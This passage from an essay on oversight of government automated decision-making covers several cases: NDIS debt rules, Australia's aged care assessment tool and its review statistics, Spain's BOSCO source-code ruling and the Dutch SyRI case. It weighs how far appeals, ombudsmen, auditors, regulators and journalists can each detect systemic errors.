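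Amendments to the bill require the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and require someone with no connection to the agency to review the law in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's August fact sheet, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), adds that the agency must tell people why they owe a debt, give them 28 days to respond and explain any decision to recover it. The debt rules address one of Robodebt's worst features, but seven days gives people only enough time to read a description of an automated system, not to test it.

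### Why appeals rarely expose a faulty system

An appeal gives an independent person the whole file and the power to change the result, but it is a poor way to find a fault that affects many people. Suppose a programming error causes 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 refusals in a year. If people appeal 3% of refusals, whether or not the error caused them, the tribunal gets 3,000 cases, and 60 involve the error. Forty tribunal members would each hear 75 appeals, of which only one or two involve the error. Every member might correct those cases without suspecting a pattern. Even a member who suspected one could usually only order the agency to pay the person who appealed, not to reopen the other 1,940 refusals.

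The agency can also stop a fault from reaching a judge. Suppose a woman disputes a $2,000 debt, and the agency calculated 100,000 other debts the same way. She can win $2,000, but a ruling that the method is unlawful could cost the agency $200 million. The agency therefore has a strong reason to cancel her debt before the hearing, as Australia's Department of Human Services did with Madeleine Masterton's. If an agency concedes its weak cases and fights its strong ones, the published rulings will make its system look more lawful than it is. A class action makes this harder, because paying one person doesn't end the case.

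Australia's aged care system illustrates what individual reviews can and can't do. In November 2025 the government made an Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for deciding how much home support older people receive. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the tool's classification, even when it gave less support to someone whose health had worsened. iTnews reports that people requested 834 internal reviews. Aged Care Guide reports some of the outcomes. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

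Reviewers therefore changed about 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This was a strong reason to examine the tool, which nobody had trialled before its launch, although the figure, as with Idaho's care budgets, isn't the tool's error rate. Yet each successful review helped only one person. According to Chaney, the government introduced a way to override the tool only after a revolt in the Senate, and the override covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

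Australian appeals may also become less thorough. In February 2026 Parliament let the tribunal decide more cases without an oral hearing (Hall & Wilcox, *No hearing?*, 2026). ASRC (2026), which represents asylum seekers, told a parliamentary inquiry that another bill proposed letting the tribunal's registrars dismiss applications with no reasonable prospect of success. Both measures could shorten waiting times. But a tribunal member who works only from the papers may have no more information than the software used, and a registrar who thinks an agency's method is settled may dismiss a case that would have shown the method was wrong.

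### What each checker can see

| | Code and models | Data and decisions | Power to change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | If relevant to the case | Mostly the disputed decision | Binding orders |
| **Ombudsmen** | Through the agency's records | Complaints, or more in a wider inquiry | Usually recommendations |
| **Data protection authorities** | If needed to check how an agency uses personal data | Extensive | Fines and bans on using data |
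| **Public auditors** | Usually, by law | Can sample any decisions | Reports to lawmakers |
| **Journalists** | Whatever they can obtain | Whatever agencies, claimants or sources share | Publicity |

Data protection authorities have the best combination of access and sanctions, but they oversee only the handling of personal data. The Dutch authority could punish the misuse of nationality data, but the all-or-nothing repayment rule was largely outside its remit. The tax administration's false statements also misled it for nearly two years, so even a regulator with strong powers needs to check what officials tell it against the system itself.

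An ombudsman can investigate any kind of unfairness but has to choose the scope of each investigation. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the Australian Ombudsman was examining complaints about the assessment tool, not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described the same investigation more broadly, as covering the tool's use. An ombudsman who reads only complaints will learn nothing about people who accepted a wrong result.

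Public auditors are better placed to find those people, since they can draw a random sample of decisions without waiting for anyone to object. They also know how to test an organisation's records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that six failed its basic requirements. But an auditor must cover the whole government and may not look at a particular benefits system for years.

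Journalists have no power to compel agencies to cooperate. How far Lighthouse Reports could test the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam depended on what each city released, whether deliberately or by mistake. But journalists can investigate a system that every official body has ignored, and publish without the agency's approval.

### Spain's fight over source code

Spain gives some households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. Electricity companies enter applicants' details into BOSCO, a fairly simple government program that checks them against official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies. A Spanish foundation took seven years to win the right to see BOSCO's code.

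Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing people who appeared to qualify. In 2018 it asked for the program's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the specification and test results but treated the code as protected intellectual property. Civio went to court and lost twice. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

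The court held that intellectual property does not automatically override the public's right to information, and that judges must weigh one against the other. The public interest was strong in this case because BOSCO applied the law to individual people. The government also argued that hackers could exploit the code, but the court replied that the prospect of disclosure gives an agency a reason to design safer software.

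Civio needed the code as well as the specification because a specification only describes what a program is supposed to do. If the law lets a widowed pensioner qualify and the program leaves her out, a programmer can find the missing condition by reading the code. But the code would not show that a tax record was out of date, and the code that runs a language model would reveal almost nothing about why the model refused someone. To check a system like that, Civio would have needed permission to submit test cases. A household that wrongly lost its discount in 2018 also needed help long before 2025.

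### Fraud, trade secrets and paperwork

Officials often object that openness helps people cheat. Australia's consultation asked how to balance transparency against protecting "sensitive information about business processes and systems". AFDO's *Use of automated decision-making (ADM) by government* (2025), a response from disability organisations, argued that transparency is key to using automation well.

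The objection that disclosure helps people cheat is weak for eligibility rules, because the conditions for a benefit are already public law and someone who arranges her affairs to meet them is entitled to the money. The objection is stronger for risk models. If people learn that a model flags claims with no telephone number, a cheat will supply one. But an agency can publish what kinds of data the model uses and how often it wrongly flags each group without publishing the exact scoring, and it can show a regulator everything. It can also check some claims at random, which a cheat can't avoid by knowing how the model works.

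The Dutch government relied on the fraud argument to defend SyRI, a system that linked official databases to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. The government would not reveal the model or its indicators, in case people changed their behavior to escape detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, largely because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

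Companies have a legitimate interest in trade secrecy, since they may lose business if competitors can copy their products. But an agency can insist on access before it signs the contract, as Canada's directive requires. A judge can restrict who sees the material, as the Idaho court proposed for a secret scoring manual. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer would not disclose how it had trained its software, and the court held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased. Some vendors may charge more for access or refuse to bid. An agency should accept this, because otherwise it will be unable to defend its decisions.

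The objection that audits turn into paperwork has the most evidence. Rotterdam had a script for detecting bias but never ran it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but nobody could tell, because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to their tools.

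A duty is harder to satisfy with paperwork if it requires a result that someone else can reproduce. An agency can truthfully say on a form that it considered bias, even if it did so for only five minutes. To report how many refusals in a random sample were wrong, it must have an outside reviewer check those decisions. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands deserves some weight here, since staff can't reopen claims while they are filling in forms. If an agency has the resources for only one of the two, it should choose the sample review over the form.
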